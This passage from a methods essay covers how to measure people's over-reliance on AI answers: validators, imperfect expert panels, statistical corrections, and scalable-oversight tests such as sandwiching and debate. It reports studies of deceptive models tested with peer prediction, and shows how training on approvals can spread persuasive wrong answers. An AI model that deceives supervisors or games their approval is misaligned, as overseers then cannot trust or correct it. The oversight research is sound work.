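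The validator may have worked just as well on the unsolved questions, despite the drop from 31% to 11%. The test results imply that it passed about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones. The next table applies those rates to 1,000 answers.

| Right answers among the 1,000 | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 44 | 96 | 31% |
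| 40 | 14 | 106 | 12% |

About 13% of the answers in the test were right, as in the first row. If only 4% of the answers to the unsolved questions were right, an equally good validator would produce a result close to what Nie and colleagues observed. A validator's record on solved questions can therefore be misleading when the unsolved ones are harder.

A validator this weak can't supply reference answers for a reliance study. Someone who rejected all 91 checked answers would have been right 81 times, but an answer key that treated every passed answer as correct would give them an under-reliance rate of 100%. The validators also can't safely rank AI systems. Across the six validators the researchers compared, four different models came first, and simple validators tended to overrate answers from their own developer's models. Validators could more realistically be used to choose which answers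 experts should read first. Nie and colleagues tested that use, but not with participants deciding whether to rely on the answers.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The main objection to scoring people against each other is that a shared error looks the same as a correct answer. For example, an AI might get 80 of 100 yes/no questions right. One group of peers uses the AI and accepts all its right answers and 15 of its 20 wrong ones. Another group works without it and also gets 80 right, with errors unrelated to the AI's. We can compare someone who always follows the AI with someone who is always right.

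| Participant | Correct answers | Matches with peers who used the AI | Matches with peers who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 80 | 95 | 68 |
| Always right | 100 | 85 | 80 |

Scoring the two people against peers who used the AI ranks them in the wrong order, and scoring them against an expert panel that consulted the same AI could do the same. In a similar example from Lehmann about labelling pictures, a person who recognises an Iberian lynx but expects others to write only "lynx" does better by leaving out "Iberian".

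Scoring against the peers who worked alone puts them in the right order. If a participant is right with probability a, the peers are right with probability b, and their errors are independent, the chance that they match is:

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = (1 − b) + a(2b − 1)

This rises with a whenever b is above 0.5. The peers can make many mistakes and still rank the participants correctly, as long as their mistakes are unrelated to the participants' mistakes.

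Defenders of these methods reply that good design can make errors independent enough. Karger and colleagues choose forecasters with strong records and keep the teams apart. Their COVID-19 teams met both conditions and still underestimated deaths by about a quarter. Keeping teams apart prevents them from copying each other, but these forecasters drew on published disease models and news stories available to both teams.

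Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction merely rewards answers that resemble the majority's. They used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and models from different developers, and the method could still tell the honest models from the deceptive ones in many cases. These results answer the objection better than pointing to good records does. But the deceptive models had been told to deceive, so the experiments don't show that peer prediction would catch a false claim that honest models had all learned from the same websites.

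Researchers can look for shared errors by including questions whose answers they know but the participants don't. If people who score well against their peers also score well on these questions, the peer scores are more credible. The check is weaker when the open questions are much harder than the ones with known answers, as the validators' results show.

If researchers can afford to establish even a few answers, they may not need to pay people for agreeing with each other. Lehmann notes that ordinary scoring rules still reward honesty when each answer has only a chance of being checked. For example, a laboratory could ask people about ten unreplicated studies, record their answers before and after AI advice, and then pick one study at random to replicate. Nobody would know in advance which study would determine their pay, so they would have a reason to answer all ten carefully. The replication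 would also provide a reference answer for measuring reliance on the AI's advice about that study.

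## Correcting the results when the reference answers contain mistakes

Even a small share of mistakes in an expert panel's verdicts can badly distort measured reliance.

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. People accept 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so their true over-reliance is 40% and their true under-reliance is 5%. An expert panel judges every answer and mislabels 10% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

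| | Panel passes | Panel fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 720, of which people accept 684 | 80, of which people accept 76 |
| Wrong answers | 20, of which people accept 8 | 180, of which people accept 72 |

The researchers know the column totals but not how many answers in each column are right or wrong. People accepted 148 of the 260 answers the panel failed, so measured over-reliance is 57%. But 76 of those 148 answers were correct, and people were right to accept them. People rejected 48 of the 740 answers the panel passed, so measured under-reliance is 6.5%, which is much closer to the true rate.

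As before, let a be the share of the AI's answers that are right, o over-reliance and u under-reliance. Let h be the share of right answers that the panel fails (its harshness) and m the share of wrong answers that it passes (its misses). Then:

Measured over-reliance = [(1 − a)(1 − m)o + ah(1 − u)] ÷ [(1 − a)(1 − m) + ah]

This is a weighted average of two acceptance rates, 40% for wrong answers and 95% for right ones. When the AI is more accurate, a larger share of the answers the panel marks wrong are actually right, so the 95% gets more weight. The next table keeps the people and the panel the same and changes only the AI.

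| AI accuracy | Answers the panel fails | Of these, really right | Measured over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 46% |
| 80% | 260 | 80 | 57% |
| 95% | 140 | 95 | 77% |
| 99% | 108 | 99 | 90% |

A company that measured over-reliance after each AI upgrade could conclude that its staff were becoming complacent even though their behaviour hadn't changed.

Almost all of the distortion comes from the panel failing right answers. If it failed 10% of them but never passed a wrong answer, measured over-reliance at 80% accuracy would be 56%. If it passed 10% of the wrong answers but never failed a right one, the figure would be exactly 40%. Researchers who can double-check only some of the panel's verdicts should therefore start with the fails.

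### Recovering the true rates

If researchers know the panel's error rates, they can work backwards. Let W be the share of all answers that the panel fails, x the share that the panel fails and people accept, and r the share that people accept:

W = (1 − a)(1 − m) + ah

x = (1 − a)(1 − m)o + ah(1 − u)

r = (1 − a)o + a(1 − u)

Subtracting h × r from x removes the right answers and leaves (1 − a)(1 − m − h)o. Subtracting h from W leaves (1 − a)(1 − m − h). Dividing the first result by the second gives:

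o = (x − hr) ÷ (W − h)

In the example this is (0.148 − 0.1 × 0.84) ÷ (0.26 − 0.1) = 0.4, the true rate. The formula doesn't need m. The matching formula for under-reliance needs m but not h. If y is the share of answers that the panel passes and people reject:

u = (y − m(1 − r)) ÷ (1 − W − m)

This gives (0.048 − 0.016) ÷ (0.74 − 0.1) = 0.05. Researchers can also recover the AI's accuracy, using an adjustment that Rogan and Gladen described in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

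a = 1 − (W − h) ÷ (1 − h − m)

Medical researchers use the same corrections when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cell test that seemed to detect 65% of high-grade abnormalities when doctors checked it against biopsies. The biopsies detected about 74% of cases and wrongly flagged 9% of the other patients. Correcting for these errors raised the cell test's estimated detection rate to 89%.

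In their simulations, the correction worked well when the two tests made unrelated mistakes. But when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease, it sometimes gave impossible values, below 0% or above 100%. Studies of reliance can easily have this problem, because a good AI may be wrong less than 10% of the time. If the AI in the example were right 95% of the time, and the researchers thought h was 12% when it was really 10%, their corrected estimate of over-reliance would be −12%.

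At 80% accuracy the correction is less sensitive to errors in h, but each percentage point of error still moves the result by about 2.75 points. Researchers can estimate h by mixing answers they know to be right into the panel's work. With 200 such answers, an estimated h of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which alone adds about 11 points of uncertainty to the estimate of over-reliance. If the known answers are easier to judge than the others, the estimate of h will be too low.

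The same reasoning applies when an AI judge supplies the reference answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the judge's raw score is generally biased and estimates the judge's two error rates from a set of answers that people have also labelled.

Correcting for an AI judge's mistakes may take more human work than the judge saves. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight AI models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 judge-model pairs. Using the judge to estimate the model's accuracy would have taken fewer human labels than having people check a random sample in only six pairs, even if running the judge cost nothing. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking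 a random sample. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have been almost as accurate.

### When the panel and the participants make the same mistakes

These formulas assume that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the participants', so the panel is no more likely to mark a wrong answer correct if participants accepted it than if they rejected it. This assumption is often doubtful, because an argument that persuades an engineer may also persuade an expert.

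The next table shows three panels that judge the same 1,000 answers. Each passes 20 wrong answers and fails 80 right ones, so their error rates are identical. True over-reliance is 40% in every row.

| Panel's mistakes | Accepted answers among the 260 it fails | Measured over-reliance | Corrected over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the participants' | 148 | 57% | 40% |
| People accepted all 20 wrong answers that the panel passed | 136 | 52% | 33% |
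| The same, and people rejected 40 of the 80 right answers that it failed | 100 | 38% | 10% |

In the last row, the measured figure is almost right because the effects of harshness and shared mistakes happen to nearly cancel out. The correction removes only the effect of harshness, so it makes the result far worse. Corrected under-reliance for this panel would be −2.5%, which is impossible, so the researchers would at least know something was wrong, but in the middle row it would be a believable 3%.

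When participants and the panel accept the same wrong answer, measured over-reliance leaves it out. These are the most serious cases, because a real review would probably miss the error too. Suppose the AI gives 200 wrong answers and the panel never fails a right one. People accept 80 of the wrong answers, and the panel passes 20 of those 80 but fails the rest of the 200. Measured over-reliance is 60 ÷ 180, or 33%. A new version of the AI makes just as many mistakes but explains them more persuasively. People now accept 120 of the 200 wrong answers, and the panel passes 80 of those 120 but fails the rest of the 200. Measured over-reliance is 40 ÷ 120, which is still 33%, although the true rate has risen from 40% to 60%.

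In COVID-19 testing, for example, Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, re-examined a study that judged a rapid antigen test against the more sensitive PCR test. Both tests need a swab, and if the swab picks up no virus, both will probably miss the infection. The antigen test missed 15.4% of the people whom PCR identified as infected. Obradović assumed that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false alarm. Under these assumptions, the antigen test missed about 13.9% of all infected people (0.9 × 15.4%), plus up to another 10% whom PCR also missed. Its true miss rate was estimated to be between 20% and 23.9%, well above the published figure.

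Adding more judges won't necessarily help, because they may share a bias, like the experts who consulted the same AI. *JABER* (2026) proposes a system in which both people and AI provide labels. The system treats agreement as a sign of either a correct label or a shared bias, and accounts for both possibilities when deciding whether to ask for another judgement.

### Estimating error rates without a key

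Researchers who don't know the panel's error rates can sometimes estimate them from how often the experts agree. A latent-class model does this by treating the correct answer as a hidden category.

Take three experts who judge the same answers. Expert i is right with probability pᵢ, whether the answer is right or wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Experts 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is:

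A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This rearranges to 2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), and the same holds for the other pairs. Combining all three equations gives:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2A₂₃ − 1)

If the agreement rates are 74% for experts 1 and 2, 66% for 1 and 3, and 62% for 2 and 3, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. Expert 1 is therefore right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for expert 2 and 70% for expert 3, although nobody has marked any answers. We also have to assume that the experts do better than guessing, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates.

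Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general version for medical records. It allows more than two categories and gives each observer a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdict. It estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In a reliance study, researchers can include the participants as another observer. The estimated rate at which participants accept wrong answers then measures their over-reliance.

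With only two observers, researchers need two groups of cases. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two groups are enough if the observers' mistakes are independent, their error rates are the same in both groups, and the groups contain different proportions of true cases. There are six unknowns: two error rates for each observer and the proportion of true cases in each group. Each group provides three independent figures, so two groups provide just enough to estimate all six.

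Hui and Walter applied the method to two tuberculosis tests, Mantoux and Tine, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis other researchers had confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, close to the estimates. This comparison could not check false alarms, because all the patients had tuberculosis. Both tests also measure the skin's reaction to the same substance, so their mistakes may well be related. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

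For AI answers, the two groups could be easy and difficult topics, and the two observers could be the participants and the panel. But both observers would probably make more mistakes on the difficult topics, which would break the assumption that error rates are the same in both groups.

Shared mistakes also bias the estimates from latent-class models. If experts 1 and 2 in the earlier example consult the same AI and now agree 82% of the time, but are no more accurate than before, the formula estimates their accuracies at 96% and 85%. The estimate for expert 3, who worked alone, falls from 70% to 67%.

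In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 patients taking five tests, four of which tended to miss the same infected patients. They used a model that assumed the tests made mistakes independently to produce 95% intervals for how often the fifth test correctly cleared healthy patients. Only 8% of these intervals contained the true value, compared with 97% for a model that allowed for the shared mistakes. They still concluded that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

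To allow for shared mistakes, researchers must decide which observers share them and on which cases. Models based on different choices can all fit the data well and still give different error rates, according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019). Researchers should therefore fit several models and report how much the results vary.

### Combining a few careful labels with many cheap ones

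Prediction-powered inference uses cheap labels for every answer, often from an AI judge, and careful labels for a random sample. The researchers measure how far the cheap labels are off in the sample, then adjust the overall result by that amount:

Estimate = cheap result for all answers + average of (careful label − cheap label) in the sample

Over-reliance is a ratio, so researchers have to correct its numerator and denominator separately. For example, an AI judge might label 1,000 answers and experts might label 200 of them.

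| | Judge, all 1,000 | Judge, sample of 200 | Experts, same 200 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 19% | 16% | 17% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 7% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Over-reliance | 37% | 38% | 41% | 40% |

The method assumes nothing about the judge's mistakes, so it works even if the judge and the participants misjudge the same answers. But it assumes that the careful labels are correct and that the researchers chose the sample at random, or at least know each answer's chance of selection. If the experts share the participants' mistakes, the corrected result will still be wrong.

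The judge's labels improve precision only if they usually match the experts' labels. When 20% of answers are wrong, even unlimited labels from the judge will not improve the estimate of that 20% unless the judge disagrees with the experts on fewer than about 16% of answers. Newer versions of the method give less weight to a poor judge, but Choi and colleagues note that estimating the right weight from a small sample adds further uncertainty.

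Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, used prediction-powered inference to evaluate their company's search service for scientific papers. An AI agent answered 179 medical questions twice, once with web search alone and once with both web search and the service. An AI judge then checked what share of the required facts each answer contained. By the judge's count, the service raised that share by 10.0 percentage points (95% interval 5.8 to 14.2).

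Experts then labelled the answers to 40 of the questions, and the corrected gain was 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The interval was wide largely because the judge had rated the two answers the same on 88 questions, and the experts had labelled only two of those. The size of the correction was also uncertain. On the 22 questions that all three experts labelled, the gain was 24.9 points by their labels and 29.9 by the judge's. A correction based only on those questions would have lowered the overall estimate to about 5.

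The experts' labels were also somewhat unreliable. Their agreement on whether an answer stated a required fact (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53, below the minimum of 0.80 that Dorm and Vesterbacka had set in advance for deciding whether the judge was adequate. Dorm and Vesterbacka therefore did not conclude whether it was.

### Reporting a range

When researchers know the panel's error rates but can't defend an assumption about shared mistakes, they can report the full range of over-reliance values that fit the data. Obradović derived the narrowest possible ranges for medical tests, and the same calculation works for reliance.

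In the first example, people accepted 148 of the 260 answers that the panel failed. The researchers know from the panel's error rates that 180 of the 260 were wrong and 80 were right. At most 80 of the 148 accepted answers could have been right, so people accepted at least 68 wrong ones and possibly as many as 148. They may also have accepted any number of the 20 wrong answers that the panel passed. They therefore accepted between 68 and 168 of the 200 wrong answers, which puts over-reliance between 34% and 84%.

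The range is wide, but it is narrower than the 20% to 100% that would have come from knowing only the AI's accuracy and how often people accepted its answers. Researchers can narrow it further by assuming more. Obradović defines one such assumption, a "tendency to wrongly agree", which here means that when the panel misjudges an answer, people make the same mistake at least half the time.

| Assumption | Over-reliance |
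|---|---|
| The panel's and participants' mistakes are unrelated | 40% |
| No assumption about shared mistakes | 34% to 84% |
| They tend to wrongly agree on wrong answers | 39% to 84% |
| They tend to wrongly agree on both wrong and right answers | 59% to 84% |

The data are the same in every row. If the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the participants' mistakes, the uncorrected figure of 57% is far too high, but if both groups tend to make the same mistakes on both kinds of answer, it is too low. Researchers who publish only the corrected 40% are relying on an assumption they can't confirm from the panel's verdicts.

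The error rates may also be uncertain. If h could be anywhere from 8% to 12%, the range calculated without assuming anything about shared mistakes widens to about 28–92%. None of these ranges includes sampling error, which researchers have to add separately.

### A study that combines three kinds of evidence

Researchers can learn more by using several reference answers with different weaknesses. Suppose an environmental agency has an AI write reports on whether particular chemicals are toxic to bees. Its analysts accept or reject each report's conclusion, and the agency wants to know how often they accept wrong ones.

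The agency has 1,000 ordinary reports, each about a different chemical. Laboratory tests will show within the next year whether the conclusions of 200 of them are correct. The agency also has 100 reports whose conclusions match its unpublished laboratory results. The researchers copy each of these 100 and plant an error in the copy that leads to the wrong conclusion. They model these errors on mistakes the AI made in a pilot study.

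Each of 100 analysts reviews 14 reports in random order: ten ordinary ones, two altered ones and two unaltered ones. No analyst sees both versions of the same report. If about 20% of the ordinary reports are wrong, each analyst will see about two natural errors and two planted ones.

A panel of three experts judges a random sample of 400 ordinary reports without knowing the analysts' decisions. The sample should match the full set in its mix of topics or of the AI's stated confidence levels. In a simulation by Choi and colleagues with 200 human labels, the typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when the sample matched the mix of confidence levels, and 4.6 points when it had equal numbers from each level.

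The experts also judge both versions of the 100 reports with known answers, mixed in with the others, so that the researchers can estimate h. They judge the roughly 120 tested reports outside their random sample as well, but the researchers use those judgments only for comparison with the laboratory results. The total is about 720 reports and 2,160 readings. If each reading takes an hour, the panel's work will probably be the most expensive part of the study.

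| Evidence | Analysts' decisions | Expected decisions on wrong reports | Margin of error for over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 200 on altered reports, 200 on unaltered ones | 200 | 7 points |
| Expert panel, after correction | 400 | 80 | 17 points |
| Laboratory tests | 200 | 40 | 15 points |

These margins assume a true rate of about 40% and independent decisions, so the real ones would be somewhat larger.

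Suppose the panel wrongly fails 5 of the 100 unaltered reports, so h is 5%. It also fails 88 of the 400 reports in the random sample. The analysts accepted 44 of those 88 reports and 336 of the 400 overall. Measured over-reliance is 44 ÷ 88, or 50%. The corrected figure is (44 − 0.05 × 336) ÷ (88 − 0.05 × 400), or 40%.

Before combining the estimates, the researchers should check whether the panel and the analysts make the same mistakes. Suppose the panel passes 10 of the 100 altered reports, on which the analysts made 20 decisions. If the analysts accepted the report in 16 of those decisions, but accepted only about a third of the other altered reports, the two groups are probably missing the same errors. The laboratory results allow a similar check on natural errors, but if only 40 of the tested reports are wrong and the panel passes 10% of them, there will be just four to examine.

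The three estimates can differ by chance. The difference between the planted-error and laboratory-test estimates is statistically significant only if it is at least about 17 points. For the panel and laboratory-test estimates, the threshold is about 23 points. The next table shows four possible results.

| Planted errors | Panel, corrected | Laboratory tests | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
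| 38% | 41% | 44% | The differences are due to chance |
| 20% | 42% | 45% | The planted errors were easier to notice than natural ones |
| 38% | 25% | 60% | The panel missed errors that the analysts also missed |
| 40% | 42% | 70% | The tested chemicals were unusual, or the panel missed errors |

In the first case, the agency can reasonably conclude that its analysts accept about 40% of wrong reports. In the second, it should use the panel and the laboratory tests to estimate over-reliance on natural errors. The planted errors can still show which types of mistake the analysts notice most easily.

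In the third case, the agency should use the laboratory result for the tested chemicals and give a range for the rest. It shouldn't average the figures, because that would mix a biased estimate with better ones. The experts should also reread the wrong reports they approved to find out what misled them.

In the fourth case, the agency may have chosen to test the chemicals that seemed most dangerous, so the AI's errors about them may be unusually persuasive. Medical statisticians call this distortion verification bias, and the 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 51 methods for dealing with cases that nobody has verified. The researchers can calculate the panel's corrected estimate for just the 200 tested reports. If it is also near 70%, these chemicals probably are unusual, and the 42% may still be right for the full set. If it stays near 42%, the panel is probably missing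 errors, and the agency should treat the panel's figure for the untested chemicals as too low.

If the researchers can't identify the cause, they should publish all three estimates separately, along with the number of wrong reports each is based on. They should also decide how to interpret each pattern before the laboratory results arrive, so that they can't choose the explanation that makes the analysts look best.

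## Using reliance measurements to test methods of supervising stronger AI

An analyst who accepts a wrong report causes one bad decision. If a company trains an AI model on people's approvals, accepting a wrong answer also rewards the model for giving it, so the model becomes more likely to give similar answers. A company can also require people's approval before acting, for example by releasing a model only if reviewers accept the evidence that it is safe.

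Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and supervisors accept 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. They approve 63 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 22% of the approved answers are wrong. In the symbols used earlier:

Wrong share of approved answers = (1 − a)o ÷ [(1 − a)o + a(1 − u)]

On harder tasks, where the model is right only 30% of the time, the same supervisors would approve 27 right answers and 42 wrong ones. They would be no more careless than before, but 61% of the answers they approved would be wrong.

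Training can make the problem worse, because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Suppose 15 of the 30 wrong answers are persuasive and supervisors accept 95% of them, while the other 15 are obviously wrong and supervisors accept 25%. Average over-reliance is still 60%. Suppose also that each round of training makes the model reproduce the mix of answers that supervisors accepted in the previous round.

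| Rounds of training | Answers approved | Answers that are right | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 91% | 73% | 95% |
| 20 | 92% | 61% | 95% |

At first the training helps, because it removes the obvious mistakes. But people accept the persuasive mistakes slightly more often than right answers, so these mistakes gradually spread, and the approval rate keeps rising while accuracy falls. Real training is more complicated, but it has the same incentive. The average over-reliance of 60% doesn't distinguish the persuasive mistakes, which cause the fall in accuracy, from the obvious ones.

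*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that over-reliance harms training more than under-reliance does, because approving a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Under-reliance still matters. If the supervisors in the example accepted only 60% of right answers, right and wrong answers would earn the same average reward, and training would not favor right ones.

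### How sandwiching works

To find out whether a method of supervision reduces these errors, researchers need tasks that the supervisors can't check but somebody else can. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a test in 2021 under the name sandwiching. The model is "sandwiched" between non-experts, who know less than it does about the task, and experts, who can reliably judge its work. A typical study has six steps:

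1. Choose tasks that the model does better than the non-experts, and that experts can check.
2. Have the experts settle the reference answers, and keep these from the non-experts and out of the model's training.
3. Ask some non-experts to accept or reject the model's answers without special help.
4. Ask others to do the same using the oversight method, such as a debate between two AI systems.
5. Calculate over-reliance and under-reliance for each group from the hidden answers.
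6. Compare both groups with a policy of accepting everything, and with supervision by the experts.

The non-experts are in much the same situation as people supervising an AI that nobody can check, but the experimenters can still score their decisions. Comparing a supervision method with accepting every AI answer matters because a method that does no better adds work without improving accuracy.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which participants questioned an AI assistant before answering exam questions and questions about long stories. The instructions suggested asking for quotations and searching the story to confirm they were real, or asking for the best argument for each answer. They also recommended resetting the conversation now and then, because the assistant seldom contradicted its earlier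 mistakes. People working with the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone.

In a later reanalysis of this result, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) found that participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Some of the gain may therefore have come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the AI's. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so its advantage should shrink as models improve.

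### Showing people the AI's likeliest answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 items with known answers, including science questions, fact-finding, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the main test items, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of the non-specialist participants.

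The researchers first tried using the human answer only where the AI seemed unsure. This raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, but the study was far too small to distinguish that from no gain. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were. On the deception transcripts, the AI was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

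A separate group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the 122 items where the AI was least confident. Individual accuracy was 28.4% without this help and 38.3% with it, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The next table shows where the gain came from.

| | AI right (46 items) | AI wrong (76 items) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People who saw the two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |

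Only the gain in the first column is statistically significant. People took the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when its main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

The 61% slightly overstates over-reliance. On the items the AI got wrong, people who took a suggestion were still right 22% of the time, presumably because one of the two suggestions was sometimes correct even though the AI's main answer wasn't. People therefore took a wrong suggestion on about 48% of these items. Even so, if a company had used these choices as approvals in training, at least 44% of the suggestions it rewarded would have been wrong.

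A better interface might help. Xu and colleagues noticed that suggestions worked best when they made checking easier, for instance by pointing to one idea to look for in a long story. On tedious tasks, people accepted wrong suggestions to save effort. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

### Confirmation bias in oversight

Supervisors often know the AI's answer before they check it, and they may believe that the AI is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied how this affects their judgement by telling participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

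In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned a chatbot, then answered again. The researchers had collected the chatbot's own answers beforehand, and three of the four were right. Participants' final answers were 71% accurate, significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all of the chatbot's answers.

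Before questioning the chatbot, half the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Reading them didn't significantly improve participants' overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate on questions the AI had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

In 72 cases, a participant was right although the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant got it to make contradictory statements, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. Looking for contradictions would be less useful with a newer model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

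In the second study, which allowed much more time, 106 freelancers each researched 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes online per question after reading GPT-4's answer. Half of them also received an AI-written list of things to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, and accepting every GPT-4 answer would again have scored 75%. Ten other people who never saw an AI answer averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

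Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any claim in the AI's argument as support for its conclusion. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, available only to the later participants, did not prevent this.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of reliance in a study like this. On questions with two options, someone who accepts every wrong answer and rejects 1.3% of the right ones scores 74%, the same as someone who rejects every wrong answer and about 35% of the right ones. If their approvals were used to train the model, the first person would reward all of its mistakes and the second none.

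### Debates and single advisers

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. A judge who hears both sides may also be less vulnerable to confirmation bias than one who hears only the AI's preferred answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the comparison group, a single AI adviser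 answered questions and argued for the statement the researchers assigned it, which was true in some sessions and false in others.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. The vote reused judgements from the debate experiments, so it isn't independent evidence.

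The 16-point gain in the second row needs some caution. These participants began below 50%, so random guessing afterwards would have raised their accuracy by about 9 points. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The third row strengthens the case for debate, because a larger group started near 50% and reached 63.0% before any discussion, which didn't raise accuracy further.

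After debate, confident judgements were more likely to be right. Across the second and third groups, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A company could train a model on only the confident judgements, but it would have to discard nearly three-quarters of the total.

The comparison with a single adviser is less informative when the adviser argues for false statements as often as true ones. Accepting everything it says is then a bad policy, whereas a real AI system may be right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each method with an adviser that argues for the answer it would give itself. When they published in 2025, they knew of no public test in which a method using human judges had beaten such an adviser built on a leading model.

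Weaker AI judges mostly did not benefit from the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models already scored around 85% or more before the debate, so they had less room to improve than people did, which may partly explain the contrast between human and AI judges.

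### Debate as a source of reward

Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a way to label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, so that the labels could serve as rewards. They used only AI judges, and the tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles that a computer could mark. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model argued for its own answer without a critic, so no model had to defend an assigned position.

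Debate helped in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In those three, the judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the earlier example, cutting over-reliance from 60% to 50% would reduce the share of approved answers that are wrong from 22% to 19%. The improvement is modest for one round, but training repeats the effect many times.

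In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. These judges also checked much less themselves once a critic was present, and summarised its objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues propose asking, before using debate, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

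Removing the later rounds of debate made no measurable difference, and most of the benefit came from a single critique. AI-written critiques similarly helped people find bugs inserted in code. A company could therefore get most of the gain from one critique, at a lower cost than a full debate.

### Steering the work before it is done

Debates and critiques help people judge a finished answer. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried to help non-experts specify what they wanted before the AI started work. Their system divides a vague request, such as a website for sharing recipes, into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't know" or "don't care". The system updates the tree after each answer and finally writes a detailed specification.

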